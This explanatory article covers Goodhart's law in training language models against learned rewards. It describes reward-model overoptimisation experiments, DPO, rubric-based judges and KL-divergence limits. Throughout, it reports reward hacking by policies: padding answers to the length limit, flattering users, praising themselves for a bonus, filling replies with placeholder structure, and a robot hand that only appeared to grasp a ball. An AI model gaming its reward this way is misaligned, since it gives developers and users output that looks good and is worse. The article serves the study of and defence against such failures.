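# Goodhart's law in optimising learned rewards, and limits on exploration that contain the damage

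## Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. The law applies to artificial intelligence because engineers often cannot directly measure what they want a system to do, so they train it to score well on something they can measure. For example, a news service that wants its readers to be better informed can count their clicks. A laboratory that wants a chatbot to give honest and useful answers can ask people to compare answers two at a time. Training on such a substitute usually helps at first, but past some point the score can keep rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse.

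### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the outputs are the possible replies, and the rule is a large neural network. A reward is a score for an output. Optimisation is any procedure that raises the average score, whether by adjusting the network or by picking among its outputs. The base policy is the policy before optimisation.

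The true reward is the score that would capture what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it during training. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training optimises instead. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Reward hacking, an overlapping term, means gaining proxy reward in a way that the designer did not intend and that does not serve the true objective. For example, a chatbot might win approval by flattering its users.

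Some proxies, such as click counts, are measured directly, but many are learned. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the usual procedure for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two outputs for the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by assigning a single number to any output. The developer then trains the policy to raise that number, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

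The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

When two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The data determine the scores only for the sorts of output that people compared, and scores for anything else are extrapolations. The choices may also favour some feature that has little to do with quality. Gans models this by writing the proxy as a weighted sum of true quality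 and a "spurious" feature.

### Goodhart's observation

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. Other countries had similar trouble. Central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of a measure of the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had so far been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

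At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, says his paper contains the first reference to the law. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart. He warned that the more officials base decisions on a social indicator, the more likely it is to be corrupted and the more they distort whatever it monitors.

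Goodhart made modest claims for the remark, which *Goodhart's law* describes as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. Later writers have often cited it as though it were a theorem. It leaves open why a regularity collapses and how bad the result will be, both of which matter when deciding how hard to optimise a proxy.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

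Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. In their model, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts only states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder.

In the regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get better players than one who drafts at random, but they will not be as good as the coach would expect from their height. If the goal and the noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, candidates whose proxy scores are four points above average have true scores that average only two points above. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.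 It is also the mildest of the four, since in this simple model a higher proxy still means a higher goal on average, though the goal falls short of what the proxy suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, includes a partial remedy, a Bayesian estimate that discounts high scores for the noise they probably contain. This removes the predictable overestimate but does not always lead to a better choice.

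The extremal effect arises when selection pushes into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. For example, a wind gauge that under-reads above its design speed is a poor guide to damage in the worst storms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the world may work differently at the extremes, so that even a perfect fit to ordinary data would mislead. In both cases there may be little or no warning, because weak optimisation never reaches the region where the proxy fails.

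Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimises a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example for reward models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its scores will then yield longer answers that are no better.

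The adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This effect is probably the closest of the four to what Goodhart had in mind, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models it for machine learning. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data to raise their predicted outcome. If a characteristic has weight β in the formula, and altering it by an amount a costs ca²/2, each person alters it by β/c and the prediction comes out too high by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the error. A statistician who foresees this can subtract the error and recover accurate predictions, but people still bear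 the cost of altering their data, even though they no longer gain from it.

In AI, the adversary can be a policy rather than a person, because a search over a rich enough space of policies may find some that manipulate the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged the models of 2022 too weak to do this, so they did not expect to see it in their experiments. They cautioned that their results might not extend to models strong enough to do it.

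Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four effects often occur together. According to *Embedded Agency*, they tend to appear in sequence as optimisation strengthens, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A developer who has dealt with the noise in a reward model at one level of optimisation therefore has limited reason to trust the model under stronger optimisation.

Goodhart's law can also be divided more crudely, by result instead of mechanism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong where it does harm. They prove that which of these happens depends on how often the measure is very badly wrong. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, make harm more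 likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later gives a formal version that does not assume the goal and the error are independent.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

How hard a policy has been optimised is usually measured by how far it has moved from the base policy, using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Each output has a probability under the new policy and a probability under the base policy. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over the new policy's outputs and measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always produces an output that the base policy produced one time in fifty, the divergence is the logarithm of 50, or about 3.9 nats.

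Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy, and it involves no training. It draws n outputs from the base policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the base policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

### An example with three outputs

Gans shows the whole process in a small example. A prompt has three possible outputs, and the proxy is 60% true reward and 40% spurious feature. The third output is rare and has a low true reward, but it scores high on the spurious feature.

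| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks excellent on the base policy's own outputs, where its correlation with the true reward is about 0.88. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it gives the highest reward to the third output, which has the lowest true reward. A developer who collected human comparisons by drawing pairs from the base policy would see the third output in only about four pairs out of a hundred.

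Best-of-n sampling selects the third output whenever it appears among the n draws, because it has the highest proxy reward. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The second output is selected only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and the first output is selected in the remaining cases.

| n | Chance of first | Chance of second | Chance of third | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
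|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.847 | 0.003 | 0.149 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 2.45 |

Up to n = 4, selection mostly replaces the second output with the first, and each replacement gains 0.3 of true reward. By n = 8 the second output is almost never selected, so further selection can only replace the first output with the third, which adds 0.02 of proxy reward and loses 0.5 of true reward each time. Between n = 8 and n = 64, the mean proxy reward rises by about 0.01 and the mean true reward falls by almost 0.29. From n = 19 onwards the mean true reward is below its starting value, and it tends to 0.4 as n grows without limit. Someone who watched only the proxy would see a curve that rises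 and flattens out, as it generally does when optimisation succeeds.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the example is closest to the extremal effect, because the damage comes from outputs that ordinary sampling rarely produces. The damage can also occur without best-of-n sampling. In Gans's own version, a developer trains the policy against the proxy with a penalty of strength λ on the KL divergence. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each base probability by e^(proxy reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With λ at 0.05, the mean true reward is about 0.857, better than best-of-n ever achieves here. It drops to 0.784 with λ at 0.01 and 0.555 with λ at 0.005, and as λ approaches zero it also falls to 0.4.

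Gans chose these numbers to illustrate a point, and they are not evidence of how often real reward models have a third output of this kind, or how much optimisation it takes to find one. Experiments can show both, and researchers have measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

### Views on containing the damage

Researchers differ on what to do about it. Some favour keeping the policy close to its starting point during training, with a divergence budget that caps how far it may move, because the proxy is most reliable on outputs like those that people have judged. Others favour correcting the reward itself, for example by collecting fresh comparisons on the outputs that the policy now produces. People who run recommendation and advertising systems often put more weight on offline evaluation, which uses data recorded under another policy to estimate how a new policy would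 perform before it goes live. Others rely on limited live trials. They cap exploration, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain, at a set share of traffic or a maximum loss against the baseline policy already in use. They then release the new policy to growing shares of users, with a check before each increase. The most pessimistic view is that no fixed limit is enough, which draws on a proof that every non-trivial proxy can be hacked over a wide enough set of policies.

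Many authors combine these views. For example, Gans recommends filtering and selection after training where practical, and a stronger KL penalty where a developer has to train preferences into the policy.

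## What happens to true performance as a learned reward is optimised harder

Most experiments with language models have found the same pattern as the three-output example. True performance improves when optimisation against a learned reward begins, reaches a peak and then declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The height of the peak and the amount of optimisation needed to reach it depend on the reward model, its preference data and the optimisation method. A few runs showed no decline before researchers stopped them.

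### Human judges and Reddit summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports the decline with people as the judges. The team, at OpenAI, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using reinforcement learning from human feedback, with paid labellers making the comparisons. They varied the strength of the KL penalty to produce a series of policies optimised increasingly hard against an early version of the reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who posted.

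Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that the labellers liked better. With heavier optimisation, their approval fell below the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be worse.

The project's reward models were good by ordinary standards. On news articles, which were not in its training data, the larger of the final models agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The models still made odd errors. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised the smaller model's score about two times in three, even for a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice.

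The team also used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to optimise against ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with any of the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE was also less accurate for better policies. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models trained only to imitate human summaries, but on pairs from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. In this task, overoptimisation began later with a learned reward than with ROUGE, but it still happened.

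### Replacing people with a gold model

Human labels cost too much to trace such a curve in detail, because each point needs many comparisons and neighbouring points differ only slightly. In their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, replaced the human labellers with a model. The paper was the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in language models.

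"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project as the "gold" standard, defining its score as the true reward. A base policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

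The average gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Individual prompts were more erratic, but the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the fall. With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it selected a muddled sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

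### The two fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured distance from the base policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score followed a different formula for each method, where α and β are constants fitted to the data and log is the natural logarithm:

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
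| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The lower rows follow from the top one, since each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the peak heights. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

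After true performance peaks, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where the peak occurred, or four times the KL divergence, since distance is the square root of the divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

Best-of-n rarely gets that far in practice because the number of samples it needs grows roughly exponentially with KL divergence, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. When the outputs are so varied that no two draws are alike, the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula from Stiennon and colleagues. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, true performance peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt.

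The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less stringently, by fitting it to the early part of each run and checking it against the later part. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d. A developer who sees only the proxy therefore cannot use these curves to tell where the gold score peaks.

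### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimised harder before true performance fell. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β shrank as the reward model grew, so true performance peaked after more optimisation and at a higher level.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and optimising against them achieved little. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many did substantially better. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to cross this threshold, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that this conflicts with other internal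 findings and may be peculiar to their set-up. The constants depended less cleanly on the amount of data than on model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to fit a law relating the achievable gain to the number of comparisons and the KL divergence.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

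Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence may come from changes in wording that affect neither the learned reward nor true performance. But a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. The KL divergence from one method is therefore a poor guide to the effects of another.

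Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average reward, even though the reinforcement-learning policies had moved further from the starting point.

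Most of the reinforcement-learning runs in the 2022 experiments had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh data could help. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, with α and β unchanged. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of d(α − β log d + β log k). This is βd log k more than a single run gives, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation with a gold model, found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round and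 that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

### Why noise alone cannot produce the fall

One might guess that the policy gets worse because it selects more and more for noise in the proxy, which is the regressional effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove that ordinary noise cannot have this result. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with proxy reward p, the average true reward is

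E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where E stands for the mean and Var for the variance. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward, and it is always positive. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is a quarter, and each extra point of proxy reward still brings a quarter of a point of true reward on average. More noise flattens the line but cannot make it slope downwards. The same formula holds approximately for noise of any shape within a very narrow range.

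The gold score fell as the proxy score rose, so these assumptions must have failed in the experiments. Heavy-tailed error could be the cause, but the researchers mainly suspect the extremal effect, on kinds of output that were missing from the reward model's training data. They interpret the amount by which α falls short of the slope of the proxy score as the effect of noise, and β as the effect of failures on unfamiliar outputs. On this interpretation, β shrinks in larger reward models because they handle unfamiliar outputs better. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

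### What a gold model can show about people

A gold model makes the true reward easy to measure throughout training. It also isolates one source of error, the gap between a judge and a reward model trained on a limited number of that judge's choices. The 2022 experiments are strong evidence that this gap is enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. The similar result with human labellers suggests that this general pattern does not depend on the judge being a model.

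Labellers may choose an answer that only looks right, and a gold model cannot measure how far their choices are from what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In their own set-up, a reply that exploits a flaw in the gold model counts as good. This probably happened with the riddle. At n = 30,000, the proxy selected a sentence describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water, and the gold model gave it 0.55, a higher score than it gave "A sponge".

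The figures may not hold for human judges either. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, whereas the researchers on the Reddit project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared errors. Shared errors do not appear as a gap between the two models, so the synthetic curves could make overoptimisation look milder than it would be with human judges. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular number of nats as a safe limit.

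### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They start from the same formula that Gans uses for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ. Solving this formula for the reward gives every policy an implicit reward, equal to λ times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model in place of a reward model's score and adjusts the policy to fit people's choices.

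In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summary task, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often a policy's summary beat the human one. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest policy did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest policy began to decline almost at once, while the largest declined less and showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, did not remove the fall.

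The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore confirm that performance rises and then falls, but they do not favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little a set of comparisons determines about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one favouring the first reply over the second and one the reverse. The training objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two replies. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them satisfies the objective fully, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third reply, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task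 with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to outputs outside the data.

*RePO* (2025), a newer method in this family, produced a similar rise and fall in performance with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The comparison is looser because those experiments varied how strictly the method filters its training data and did not measure KL divergence.

### Rewards from judge models and rubrics

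Many developers now use a language model to judge replies during training. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a judge model decides which ones a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), this reward inherits the judge's blind spots. The survey also identifies a weakness in automatic checks such as unit tests, which reward a correct final result however the model reached it.

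Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they used two models to grade its answers to a separate set of medical questions. One was the cheap judge used in training, and the other was a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later averaged about 28%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

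The stronger judge is not ground truth, but a fixed bias in it could not explain these results, because a judge that was always five points too harsh would lower the whole curve without turning a rise into a fall. A judge whose errors changed with the policy's style could produce that reversal, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which meet criteria about structure but add little content. In the science run, every late answer also reached the length limit, so truncation may account for part of the fall in that run.

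Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the reward. They added a bonus to a judge model's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise of itself. The score without the bonus served as the clean reward. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. The divergence began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good replies than in bad ones. In the other two combinations the policy did not exploit the bonus, perhaps because the feature was rare in replies to those prompts. A flaw in the reward therefore does harm only once the policy finds it. A policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical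 benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

A large fall in a benchmark score does not always mean that a model has lost the underlying skill. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-made proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%, mainly because the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded length, so replies grew until they reached the length limit, often before giving an answer. The 35 or so answers that remained are too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

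A better judge can postpone the decline or keep it from appearing during a run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with either a weak or a strong judge and compared both judges with a panel of three large models from different companies. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one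 trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Even so, the strong judge did not lead to better answers overall. When the panel of three models compared the trained medical policy with the base policy using the rubric, the trained policy won on 85.8% of prompts, but when the panel compared them without the rubric, the base policy won on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material, even when the judge applied the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the panel may share some weaknesses with the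 judges it checks, and that they trained each configuration only once.

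## The case for keeping the policy close to its starting point

The most direct response to overoptimisation is to optimise less. Developers can leave the proxy reward as it is and limit how far training moves the policy, either by penalising divergence from the base policy or by stopping early. The argument is that a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those people compared to train it, and those usually came from the base policy or something close to it.

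### Why distance from the base policy matters

This approach is attractive mainly because the developer does not need to know where the proxy is wrong. Correcting a reward model requires finding its errors, whereas a limit on divergence covers every rare kind of output at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might select the rotten one.

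This works only if most outputs in the trusted distribution are sound, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. For a language model, the base policy is a natural candidate because it has usually learned to imitate human writing, so most of its outputs are at least passable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives two reasons for staying near the base policy: the reward model learned from outputs in that region, and the language there is known to be of reasonable quality.

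A limit on KL divergence also puts a ceiling on how common any rare kind of output can become. Suppose the base policy produces some kind of bad output with probability ε and the new policy produces it with probability q. Whatever else changes, the divergence is at least

q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

In the three-output example, the harmful third output has a base probability of 2%. Raising this to 10% requires a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 0.08 nats, raising it to 20% requires at least 0.30, and producing the output every time requires 3.9. A limit of 0.3 nats therefore keeps the probability to about 20% or less, however highly the proxy scores that output.

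### The KL-penalised optimum

In practice, developers more often use a penalty than a hard budget. For a single prompt, write b(y) for the base probability of output y, p(y) for its probability under the new policy and r(y) for its proxy reward. Training tries to maximise the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence:

Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) log(p(y)/b(y)).

(Most papers call the penalty strength β instead of λ.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so the rate at which the objective changes with p(y) must be the same for every output. That rate is

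r(y) − λ(log(p(y)/b(y)) + 1).

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) = b(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of b(y) e^(r(y)/λ) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

A second argument, in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), confirms that p* maximises the objective. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into λ log Z minus λ times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when p equals p*. Penalised training therefore has a definite target, rather than pushing the reward up until something stops it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as a Bayesian update, in which the base policy is the prior belief about which outputs are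 good and the reward is evidence that revises it.

Under this formula, an output that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero. The penalised optimum multiplies the base odds between any two outputs by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in their proxy rewards. No other policy with the same divergence has a higher average proxy reward, since it would then score better on the objective than the optimum. Because the optimum must score at least as well on the objective as the base policy, its divergence cannot exceed its gain in average proxy reward divided by λ.

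### The penalty in the three-output example

The following table applies the formula to Gans's example, in which the outputs have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

| λ | Chance of first | Chance of second | Chance of third | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
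| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

A moderate penalty works well here because the reward gap is large where the proxy ranks outputs correctly and small where it ranks them wrongly. The first output scores 0.14 above the second, so with λ at 0.05 its odds relative to the second rise by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16. The third scores only 0.02 above the first, so its odds relative to the first rise by a factor of 1.5. With λ at 0.005, the third output's factor becomes e^4, or about 55, which is enough to overcome its rarity.

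The right penalty therefore depends on the size of the proxy's errors. If the proxy had given the third output 0.90 instead of 0.64, the policy would produce that output 91% of the time under the same penalty of 0.05, which was nearly ideal before. A hard limit on the policy's divergence from its starting point is safer when the proxy's errors are unexpectedly large. If the developer set the limit at 0.47 nats, the divergence originally produced by the 0.05 penalty, the policy could not choose the third output more than about 26% of the time under any proxy.

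### Penalties compared with early stopping

A penalty may add complexity without working better than early stopping. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it improved the gold score no more than early stopping did, though they cautioned that this result might depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slows the drift from the base policy. The researchers say they do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the base policy.

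Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at all of them, as measured by a gold-standard judge model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that a penalty often helped. Its experiments trained small language models with three kinds of reward: a learned reward model for general instructions, a small judge model that graded school maths answers, and a fixed rule that checked maths answers and their format. The table shows win rates against reference replies for the instructions and accuracy for the maths.

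| Reward used in training | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
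| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

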